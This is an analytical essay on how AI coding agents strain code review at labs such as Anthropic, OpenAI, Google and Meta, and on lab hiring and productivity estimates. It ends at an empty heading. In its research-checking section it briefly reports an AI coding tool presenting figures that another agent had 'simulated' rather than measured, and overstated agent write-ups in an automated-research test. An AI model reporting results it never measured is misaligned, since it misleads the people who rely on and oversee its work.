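Code review means checking a proposed change before it joins the shared codebase. The reviewer works out what the change should do, looks for bugs and security flaws, and checks that a colleague could understand the code and build on it. The reviewer then approves the change or sends comments so the author can revise it. DX's *What are code reviews even for* points out that review also spreads knowledge of the codebase and shows junior engineers how experienced ones think.

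Reading code can take longer than writing it, because the reviewer has to work out what the author already knew. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes rewriting 200 lines for the sparse attention project. During training, a language model should predict each token using only the tokens before it. One wrong number in the code could also give it access to the token it is supposed to predict. The program would still run, and the model would look unusually accurate because the answers were in its input. To rule this out, a reviewer has to trace which positions each line compares, and that could easily take an hour.

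A reviewer who finds a puzzling line can no longer count on the author to explain it, because an agent may have written it. Emma Tang's data infrastructure team at OpenAI receives programs for a system called Flink from colleagues who have never learned to use it. When something breaks, the author often can't help, according to the publication Every.

### A queue with eight times as many changes

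Suppose a team of ten engineers submits 40 changes a week, and each change takes half an hour to review. The reviews take 20 hours a week, within the 24 the team sets aside. Agents then raise output eightfold, the increase Anthropic reported for merged code in the second quarter of 2026. The team now submits 320 changes a week, which would take 160 hours to review, or two full days a week for every engineer.

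If the team still has only 24 hours a week for review, it can review 48 changes, and another 272 join the queue each week. After four weeks, 1,088 changes are waiting, and a new one would wait more than five months. If the team merged only fully reviewed changes, its merged output would rise by just 20%, from 40 changes a week to 48. To keep up in 24 hours a week, it would have to spend four and a half minutes on each change, or review 15% of them fully and let software check the rest.

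Anthropic's eightfold figure counts code that staff merged, so a review queue cannot have held most of it back. People either spent more time reviewing, read each line faster, or left more of the reading to software.

Reading the extra code may also bring little benefit. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitClear's analysis of codebases, which implies roughly four times as much code for about 12% more delivered value. Part of that 12% may arise because stronger developers are more likely to use AI.

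### Where review has become a bottleneck

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced an automated reviewer in March 2026 and called review a bottleneck, after code output per engineer had tripled in a year. In June, Anthropic wrote that "human code review has become a new bottleneck" as staff across the company pushed more code. The company gave no figures for waiting times or backlogs, and sells a product that addresses the problem. By autumn it was naming other bottlenecks, first merging code and then building and testing it.

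At OpenAI, the number of changes that Tang's team handles rose five- to tenfold in a year. Another OpenAI team maintains an agent that answers questions about company data. Colleagues used to message that team on Slack to ask for changes, but now they send a change that Codex has already written and ask for a review. LeadDev lists code review, testing and release checks as bottlenecks at OpenAI.

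In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026), who works in Google's Office of the CTO, described a change so large that no single reviewer could grasp it. A Google employee quoted in 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* said that AI had relieved the pressure on writing code but "everything else has become the bottleneck", including human review. Neither account is specifically about Google DeepMind.

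*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reported that the average code change at the company grew by 106% in a year, measured in significant lines of code, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, the average developer was producing about three times as much code for others to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

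### Review times, change sizes and defects

The most detailed study of review over time comes from outside the labs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their merged changes within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The number of changes had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold.

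| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes before the rise, there were 310 afterwards. The number with no human review grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99, even though each reviewer was handling twice as many changes.

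AI-written changes were also larger, with a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. He and colleagues compared changes by the same person in the same month, adjusted for size, and found the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They drew about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

Studies of public code on GitHub disagree about how agents affect review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes merged faster on average than people's, but that changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. A quick merge may mean that the task was easy, that the code was good, or that nobody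 reviewed it closely.

He et al. found no sudden fall in code quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same codebase. But these measures miss bugs nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

Boonstra's impression is that the ratio of bugs to code has stayed constant. If so, eight times as much code would contain eight times as many bugs. OpenAI's Venkat Venkataramani predicts that a year's worth of incidents could soon happen in a week, but he gives no data.

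### Automated reviewers

Anthropic runs its automated reviewer on nearly every proposed change. According to O'Reilly, five to ten agents examine the change in parallel, each with a slightly different task, and the system then removes duplicate findings. A review takes about 20 minutes. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may have ignored some bad findings without marking them.

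InfoQ (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's results, changes of more than 1,000 lines produced an average of 7.5 findings, and changes of fewer than 50 lines produced 0.5. That is at most 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines for the large changes and at least 10 for the small ones. The large changes may contain more routine code, or the reviewer may miss more in them.

By December 2025, Codex was reviewing every internal change at OpenAI. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of Codex's comments. Developers stop trusting a tool that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid them, even if that meant missing some problems. A review with no comments is therefore weak evidence that a change is safe. But Gergely hears from developers whose colleagues approve a change whenever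 the AI reviewer finds no serious problems.

Results on public projects are worse. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests and found that 45% of those with only AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68% of those with only human reviewers. Much of the AI feedback was noise. Part of the gap may be because changes that no maintainer cares about get only an automated review.

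Anthropic also tested its reviewer on past bugs and estimated that if the tool had checked every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. OpenAI describes a similar test at the software company Datadog, where engineers confirmed that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents examined. The tests used different software and standards, so the figures do not show which reviewer is better.

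Anthropic's result suggests that automated review is a useful addition, since it would have caught about a third of the bugs that escaped the checks in place at the time. It does not show that automated review could replace human reviewers, because the sample leaves out every bug they caught, and the automated reviewer might have missed many of those.

The test also gives no count of false alarms. Suppose 10,000 old changes contained 30 bugs that caused incidents, and the reviewer would have found 10 of them. If it also raised a false alarm on 5% of the other changes, engineers would have had to check about 500 warnings to find those 10 bugs. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the old code, so the result may not apply to code written by Claude. A reviewer built on the same model could miss the same mistakes that Claude missed when writing the code. The test also doesn't cover errors in training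 or research code that never caused a visible incident.

### Risk-based review, tests and smaller changes

Meta uses estimated risk to decide which code changes need human review. Its system first excludes sensitive code, then uses a model to predict how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. By default, the safest 5% of changes made by people can continue to the next step, compared with the safest half for some trusted types of automated change. A language model then reads the code and sends anything that looks risky to a human reviewer.

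By May 2026 the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged 331,000. The merged changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But the system selects changes that look safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review. A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to people and compare the results.

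OpenAI's data-agent team also focuses its review on risk, though people still look at every change. They ask extra agents to investigate specific concerns in large or risky changes, and the largest may go through more than a dozen agents. At Google, Boonstra's team attaches an AI-written summary of likely problems to every change. The team also lets reviewers approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, which avoids a 12-hour wait for colleagues in another time zone.

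Writing tests first gives reviewers less to read. In the sparse attention project, a researcher could write a test that changes the last token of a text and checks that the model's output for every earlier token stays the same. If the agent's code used later tokens when processing earlier ones, it would fail the test, and nobody would need to trace all 200 lines. Tests offer less protection if an agent writes the code and then the tests, because both may contain the same misunderstanding. Boonstra's team requires tests for AI-written code but has AI generate them.

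Smaller changes are easier to review, and DX blames some of the current overload on teams that ignore the old advice to keep changes small. But agents' work can be hard to split up. When Boonstra's team divided its enormous change, the first piece depended on the second, the second depended on the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone, and by the end of the week the main codebase was broken.

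Lopopolo's team at OpenAI accepted more mistakes rather than wait for people to check everything, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can check. That is a reasonable bet for an internal product that the team can repair in minutes, but it would be a poor one for a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. Venkataramani expects engineers eventually to review plans instead of code, which would give them less to read but depends on agents carrying out the plans correctly.

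### How much merged code does nobody read?

None of the leading labs appears to publish figures on how closely people read agents' changes. Anthropic says its automated reviewer never approves a change and leaves that decision to a person, but a person can approve a change without reading it closely. O'Reilly reports that for most changes, human reviewers skim for obvious problems and poor design and assume that the code works. The engineer who submits a change remains responsible for any bugs that appear later. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack, lands 65% of that team's product engineering changes, but this percentage does not show how closely anyone reads them.

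Human review at OpenAI varies by team. People look at every change to the data agent, but Lopopolo's team merged about 1,500 changes, roughly a million lines in total, with human review optional. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code and that engineers then reviewed it (Jacobs, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). Boonstra describes "approval fatigue", in which developers facing a constant stream of small requests click "Approve" by reflex.

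Review records from public projects offer conflicting evidence. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only 16% had a human reviewer. The type of project explains much of this low rate of human review. In projects with changes from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with less than 2% of those on people's changes.

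*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human changes. Amplifying, using samples of fewer than 300, put the share at 44% in May and June 2026 and 55% in July and August. Such estimates differ partly because researchers have to decide whether to count the person who started the agent as a reviewer or as the author. In the data used for *3100 Opinions*, that person was the only one to examine 40% of agents' changes. Someone may also have read the code without leaving a record.

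### Checking research results

Errors in research can be harder to find than errors in a product. Users complain if an export button fails, but if a bug makes sparse attention look better than it is, the lab may build the method into its next model and never learn that a different one would have worked better. Tests also help less in research, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

Running more experiments also produces more false discoveries. If agents test 100 versions of sparse attention, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, about five will look like improvements. Repeating those five tests would expose most of the false results, but it would use more computing power, and a lab can rarely repeat its largest runs.

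Agents can also report results that they never measured. One Google employee asked the company's coding tool, Jetski, where the numbers in a report came from. Jetski replied that another agent had "simulated" them and that they did not come from live systems, according to a screenshot that 404 Media described. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test of automated research are a milder case of the same problem.

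Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear how often human reviewers missed errors introduced by AI. They warned that AI-produced research might become harder to understand, for example by relying on unfamiliar mathematics. But agents' detailed logs give reviewers more steps to check. They suggested that companies re-examine past work for errors their reviewers missed. They considered this one of their most laborious proposals, and it can count only errors that someone eventually discovers.

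### Do reviewers lose the skills they need?

Some Anthropic staff worry that they need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by leaving the coding to it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One engineer interviewed in 2025 explained that debugging by hand means reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, but learning how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. Another engineer said they used to recall details instantly when talking with teammates but now had to ask AI.

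A third employee worried less about their own abilities than about whether they could still use AI safely for work that mattered. A senior engineer said the worry would be greater for someone junior, because they themselves had learned what good code looked like by writing it "the hard way". Some staff occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice.

Other staff reject the worry. One said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another agreed that their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary. A third said that people who fear "getting rusty" assume that coding will someday return to the way it was. That may be right about writing code, but reviewers still have to recognise bad code even if they no longer write any themselves.

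Several engineers compared agents to high-level programming languages, which freed programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. Most programmers then stopped understanding memory deeply, which one engineer considered a real loss. The comparison is reassuring only if agents are similarly dependable. Programmers can usually ignore what happens beneath a high-level language because the software that translates it rarely makes mistakes, whereas agents still make mistakes that people have to find.

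The interviews recorded what people felt and did not measure how well they could review code. For stronger evidence, He and colleagues cite research suggesting that relying on AI for a long time can weaken people's ability to evaluate and debug its output. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble maintaining code that others had written with AI than code written without it, but the experiment did not test the skills of people who had stopped writing code. A direct test would give code with known bugs to people who still program and people who stopped a year ago, and compare how many bugs each group finds. Many of today's reviewers learned to code before agents existed, so it may take years before any loss of skill makes them miss more bugs.

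## Whom are the labs hiring, and for what work?

Anthropic employed more than five times as many people in September 2026 as at the end of 2024, even though agents took over most of its coding during that time. Junior engineers now make up a smaller share of its hires, and its sales, finance and recruiting teams have grown faster than its technical ones. Much less evidence is available about hiring at the other labs.

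### How many people the labs employ

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Outside estimates for 2026 are lower. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 4,747, up from 1,929 in 2025, and TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, listed 4,000 in July. Part of the gap is probably due to timing, since the company was growing every month.

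If Anthropic grew at a steady rate over those 21 months, its headcount doubled about every eight and a half months. Even if nobody left, around half of its staff would then have been there for less time than that. This fits the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), of a median tenure of roughly nine months.

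Anthropic's growth may not be typical of the labs, because it started from a smaller base. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put Anthropic's staff at 300 and OpenAI's at 770 in 2023. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI units and xAI are each part of a larger company, so the parent company's headcount does not show how many people build models. In one small example from OpenAI, the team that banned handwritten code also grew, from three engineers to seven during its five-month project.

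### Technical and business jobs

Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). Anthropic says this is because business departments expand as a company grows, and because people in non-technical jobs can now build their own software with coding tools.

The junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Combining those figures with these percentages and the prospectus gives rough numbers for each group.

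| Group at Anthropic | End of 2024 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior technical staff | about 120 | about 420 | 3.5 times |
| Other technical staff | about 450 | about 2,550 | 5.6 times |
| Everyone else | about 370 | about 2,330 | 6.4 times |
| Total | about 940 | about 5,300 | 5.6 times |

The table uses the earlier percentages for the end of 2024 and the later ones for September 2026, although they match those dates only approximately. Even so, the number of technical staff clearly grew several-fold, as did the number of junior technical staff.

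Revenue growth explains much of the hiring outside technical departments. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier, and the company needed staff to sell to the new customers, draw up their contracts and recruit the people who served them. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year ending September 2025 to $6.6 million in the year ending September 2026. That ratio is a poor measure of what agents add to each person's work, because it also rises when more customers want the product.

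Some non-technical jobs, such as product management, did not grow quickly. Anthropic has seventeen engineers for every product manager, and the ratio has been rising. Hochstein was surprised, because he expected a company that can build more features to need more people deciding which ones to build. One possible explanation is that engineers now make more of those decisions themselves.

Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic had kept its administrative staff small by using AI assistants and automated checks, and by outsourcing support requests. One administrative assistant had built an agent to manage schedules and sort email. Outsourcing complicates the headcount figures, since people outside the company do some of the work that employees would otherwise do.

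### What job adverts show

TrueUp counted 406 open jobs at Anthropic in July 2026:

| Category | Open jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 148 | 36% |
| Sales | 49 | 12% |
| Business operations and programme management | 41 | 10% |
| Research | 26 | 6% |
| Finance | 23 | 6% |
| Everything else | 119 | 29% |

Software engineering was by far the largest category. Anthropic was looking for another 148 engineers even though Claude was already writing most of its code, which suggests that the company still needed engineers to work alongside agents.

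The low figure for research is harder to interpret because a research engineer who builds training experiments could be counted under either research or software engineering. OpenAI's 2026 advert for a research engineer, research scientist and AI systems engineer would fit both. The categories also don't separate out infrastructure, evaluation or safety work. The count covers only one month, so it can't show whether the mix of jobs has changed since 2024.

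Revelio Labs found 954 active Anthropic postings in 2026, more than twice TrueUp's number, and reports that new postings rose from 30 a month in 2023 to 422 a month in 2026. Either firm could count a job twice if it is open in two cities, or miss jobs that Anthropic fills without advertising. Comparisons over time are safer when they use only one firm's figures.

Job titles also leave out what people do. Software engineers hired in 2024 and 2026 could have the same title, even though the first wrote code and the second mostly directs agents. Anthropic's records of what hiring managers look for are better evidence of this change. In April 2026, a majority of its managers said that AI had led them to hire for different skills, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the company's study at length. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly valued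 autonomy and judgment over implementation skill and technical expertise in one field.

### Fewer junior engineers

Junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Adverts for junior jobs fell particularly sharply after December 2025, the month in which several staff at the labs say their own work changed most. In January 2026, managers in core technical departments began discussing a decline in demand for juniors, and by April the engineering and research teams were giving junior hiring less priority.

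Juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Their number would have stayed the same if technical hiring had tripled, but hiring may have grown by much less. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* analysed 1,680 résumés and found that 686 of the engineers joined in 2025 and 455 in 2026 up to June, an increase of about a third in the half-yearly rate. With that increase, for every 100 technical hires before, including 27 juniors, there would now be 133, including 12 juniors.

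BestHub's data are shaky. They list 15 engineers as having joined before 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, and leave out more than a thousand of the technical staff that the company's own figures imply. If the data are even roughly right, Anthropic hired fewer juniors in 2026 than a year earlier but still employed more of them than at the end of 2024.

In an interview described in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". He explained that an experienced researcher with a good idea used to need a large team to run the experiments, and now Claude can run them. The headline is overstated, since about one in eleven technical hires was still junior.

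His argument matches Anthropic's ladder of jobs, because agents now do best at the tasks on the lowest rung, which used to go to newcomers. A lab choosing between a new graduate and several more agents may therefore prefer the agents, even though in five years the graduate could be a good researcher and today's agents will be obsolete.

The largest change was in performance engineering, which means making code run faster. One interviewee said that Claude's effect on this work "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Claude's results on Anthropic's speed test make that plausible. A lab would still need someone to decide which part of a training program is worth speeding up and to notice when the faster code produces different numbers.

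Anthropic has taken some steps to protect its current staff. It tracks which jobs AI is likely to disrupt, prioritizes moving people into new roles, and gives employees stock. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, because they only help people the company has already hired.

### How much of the change is due to agents?

The most direct evidence that agents affected hiring comes from managers. In April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Since the company was still growing quickly, "hiring less" must mean less than they would have hired without AI. For example, a manager who hired seven people instead of ten could give that answer even if their team had doubled in size.

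The pattern across jobs also suggests that agents affected junior hiring. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior staff numbers grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. Revenue growth alone would not produce that difference. But experience may always have mattered more in those jobs, in which case a company that was becoming more selective would have cut junior hiring there first.

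Anthropic paid enough to be selective about whom it hired. Its pay costs came to $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is nearly $1.3 million a year, though much of it is stock rather than salary. Stock made up $1.9 billion of the $2.4 billion rise in stock and cash pay that the company reported for the first half of 2026. Competition for AI specialists had pushed pay this high across the industry. Meta reportedly offered more than $1 billion to one researcher, who left after a year.

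A company that pays this much and is about to go public can attract experienced engineers who might have turned down a start-up two years earlier. That alone could reduce its proportion of juniors. BestHub found that most of Anthropic's engineers were senior, with a median of 12.2 years' experience, and that Google was a leading source of recruits. The fall in junior job adverts weakens this explanation, because a company writes an advert before it knows who will apply. But Anthropic could have stopped advertising for juniors once it realised how many experienced people wanted to join.

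A company that quickly adds data centres, customers and products also needs people who have run large systems before, and it has little time to train anyone. If it hires a senior engineer because a data centre has to open in three months, that choice is hard to attribute to coding agents.

Agents probably caused much of the change since December 2025, when job adverts and staff's descriptions of their work shifted at about the same time. They are a weaker explanation for the decline earlier in 2025, when Claude could do much less. A better test would compare Anthropic with a company that grew as fast, paid as well and used few agents, but there may be no such company.

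Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can do the work of junior engineers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study, which appeared a few weeks before the company's stock market listing. The hiring shares come from personnel records and leave little room for exaggeration, so this objection applies mainly to how much of the decline Anthropic attributes to AI.

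### How Anthropic tests candidates

Anthropic's staff routinely work with Claude, but the company mostly assesses applicants without it. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* allows applicants to use Claude to review a résumé, research the company and practise for interviews. They must complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise. The company says it wants to assess each person's own skills.

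Technical interviews still involve writing code. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, candidates use live coding tools such as Colab and CodeSignal. They can look things up, but they should know basic syntax and the standard libraries well enough not to lose time doing so.

One good reason to test candidates without AI is that someone who cannot write a correct attention function will probably struggle to notice when an agent's version lets the model see the tokens it is supposed to predict. It also stops weak candidates from submitting work they do not understand. But many staff no longer write code by hand, and the test could reject someone who does so slowly but is excellent at specifying experiments and catching agents' mistakes.

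Take-home tests are the hardest to protect from AI use because nobody is watching the candidate. They are also usually short, self-contained and easy to score, which makes them easy for an agent. Once an agent can score as high as a strong applicant, the company learns very little from a high score unless it trusts the applicant to have followed the rules. The company can instead allow AI and set a problem that the agent cannot solve alone. Anthropic's rules allow for this, with "You may use Claude for this coding challenge" as an example of what it might tell candidates.

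Hochstein wondered whether Anthropic would create separate interviews for judgment and autonomy, now that its managers care so much about them. He guessed that the company tries to infer these qualities from ordinary coding and system design interviews. A direct test might give the candidate code, logs and an agent's report that sparse attention doubled a model's speed with no loss of accuracy, then ask whether the lab should use the method. A strong candidate would check how the agent measured accuracy on long texts before answering. Such a test takes longer to score than a coding exercise, and two interviewers could reasonably disagree about the best answer.

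### Young developers outside the labs

Dominguez recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. So far, the evidence shows a much smaller effect in the wider economy than inside Anthropic.

In a working paper published in March 2026, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured how much people were already using Claude for the tasks in each occupation. In computing and mathematical jobs, actual use was much lower than the 94% of tasks that a language model could do in theory, by one measure. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, according to TechInformed. They also found that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed jobs had fallen by 14%, though this result was barely statistically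 significant.

Both findings can be true. A company can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off, and graduates who take another kind of job or stay at university don't add to unemployment among software developers. Slower hiring should therefore appear in the data before job losses do. But with a result so close to the threshold of statistical significance, chance remains a serious possibility.

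According to Fortune, McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he still saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. A national figure could easily not show a change in one occupation, and it would certainly not show one at a few labs that employ several thousand people each.

The labs are also unusual employers because their staff have the newest models, with few limits on using them, and experienced engineers compete to work there. A company that pays ordinary salaries may find that a junior developer with an agent is the best recruit it can afford. Anthropic's hiring therefore shows what can happen at a company with its money and applicants, and it may take years to learn how many others will hire the same way.

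### Researcher headcount as a measure of automation

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how many researchers they employ, as one sign of how far AI has automated research. They consider this number relatively easy to collect and suggest that outsiders could estimate it from public sources. If a lab kept making progress with fewer researchers, AI would be a likely reason.

They also have a safety reason for tracking headcount. A lab with fewer researchers has fewer people to check what its AI systems do. If it had far fewer, a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few checks from inside or outside the company.

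Anthropic's technical staff grew roughly fivefold during the same months in which Claude went from writing a few per cent of the company's code to almost all of it. Headcount alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how much work AI has taken over. Agents can make each researcher more valuable, which gives a growing lab a reason to hire more researchers, at least until it runs short of computing power or good ideas.

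Outsiders would also have trouble counting researchers. Even their totals for Anthropic's whole staff differ from the company's by 10% or more, and a count of researchers depends on whether it includes research engineers. A lab could double its reported number of researchers by changing job titles.

Chan and colleagues recommend combining headcount with other measures, such as how a lab divides its spending between people and computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel. Much of that computing served customers, so the ratio for research alone could be quite different. Junior hiring would also be useful to track, since at Anthropic it changed direction while total headcount kept rising.

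### Why a fixed workforce is still useful for analysis

Anthropic's total output has grown since 2024 partly because the lab has kept recruiting engineers and now has several times as many people. Any estimate of how much agents contributed to that growth will be too high if it ignores hiring.

Considering a fixed group of staff helps separate the effect of agents from the effect of hiring. Suppose a lab grows from 100 researchers to 300 and runs 12 times as many experiments. Tripling the staff explains a factor of 3, leaving a fourfold increase in output per person. Some of that increase may also come from hiring, because a lab that recruits mostly senior people raises its average output even if agents contribute nothing. Asking what the original 100 people could produce with agents removes the effects of both headcount and seniority. Wilmers and colleagues did something similar by following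 the same employees over time.

New staff also take time to become fully productive. They have to learn the codebase and the company's past experiments, and experienced colleagues spend time helping them, though Claude now answers many of the questions newcomers used to ask. In a company where half the staff have been there for less than nine months, few people know which ideas failed two years ago. Hiring cannot quickly add to their number, so the group equipped to make some of the most important decisions barely grows, even at a lab that triples in size each year.

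The assumption also fits the industry better than it fits any one lab. When Anthropic hires an engineer from Google, the two companies together have as many experienced engineers as before. The total grows only as juniors gain experience, and Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. If other labs have cut junior hiring as Anthropic has, the supply of experienced engineers will grow more slowly in the 2030s as a result.

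## How much faster do staff and labs say they are working?

In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. A month later, the company said AI had not doubled the pace of its research. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup. These claims are about different things, and more than one of them can be true.

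Speed on a task is how much faster a person finishes one piece of work. Researcher uplift is how much AI multiplies a person's useful output across the whole job, including the parts AI does not help with. R&D speedup is how much AI multiplies the pace of a lab's progress, which also depends on computing power. In the sparse attention example, an agent made the coding 12 times as fast, but the researcher could complete only 2.2 times as many projects. If the lab has no spare chips for the extra experiments, its next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

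### What Anthropic's staff have estimated

In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said on average that AI made them 50% more productive. They put the gain a year earlier at 20%. Over the same year, the share of their daily work in which they used Claude rose from 28% to 59%. About one in seven said AI had more than doubled their productivity.

Respondents to Anthropic's questionnaire chose from bands such as "I get 0-20% more done in the same time", so the averages are approximate. Anthropic also asked about the amount of work people got done rather than its value. The 2024 figure depends on people's memory of a year in which the tools changed several times.

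Anthropic compared the 50% gain from its staff survey with its own records, which show that merged code changes per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. The company says this roughly corroborates the survey, but the two figures have different baselines. The survey compares working with AI to working without it, so a rise from 20% to 50% implies only 25% more output over the year. The 67% is relative to the period before Claude Code, when engineers already had chatbots. Staff may have underestimated their gain, or the average merged change may have become smaller or less valuable once an agent could write it.

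Later estimates were much higher:

| Period | Who answered | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.2 times (average) |
| August 2025 | the same 132 | 1.5 times (average) |
| Early 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (average) |
| March 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | about 4 times (median) |

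The third row comes from a survey in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and risks. Only 16 people responded, and their answers ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, so one or two high estimates could pull up the average.

The March 2026 poll covered Mythos Preview, which staff were using before its release. According to Anthropic, respondents compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the comparison to those projects should exclude dashboards and small fixes that nobody would have made by hand, but it does not exclude extra polish on a project that would have gone ahead regardless.

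Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than four times. It says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what exactly the question meant, and that research by METR shows developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

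The median rose from 2 to 4 between the surveys for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which were at most a few months apart. Mythos Preview is a much stronger model, but the two surveys also covered different groups, and the first was tiny, so the rise is weak evidence that output itself doubled.

### METR's trial in early 2025

The METR research that Anthropic cites is a randomised trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading coding models of the time.

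Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. But they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, so their later estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

The slowdown is weak evidence about agents in 2026, which can work for hours on tasks that the models of early 2025 could not finish. Anthropic also notes that the trial used the kind of work its own staff avoided delegating in 2025, tasks in large codebases that required a lot of unwritten knowledge. Staff who choose what to delegate may gain more than developers who use AI on whatever task comes next.

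The gap between felt and measured speed may have outlasted those models, because its likely causes apply to stronger models too. Watching an agent type is less tiring than typing, and people may mistake less effort for less time. They also tend to remember the afternoon when an agent finished a week's work better than the mornings they spent correcting one. But nobody has shown that lab staff are wrong by 40 points today, so subtracting 40 points from their estimates would be a guess, and it would only reduce a fourfold gain to 3.6 times.

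METR had difficulty repeating the trial. When it began a second one later in 2025, some developers did not want to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so leaving them out would make the measured gain too small.

METR points out that better agents also make such trials more expensive. If a task takes one hour with an agent and 20 hours by hand, the experimenters have to pay for 19 extra hours each time it is randomly assigned to be done without AI. A lab whose staff took part would also lose those hours from its own research. As agents improve, outsiders therefore have to rely more on surveys.

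### How the question changes the answer

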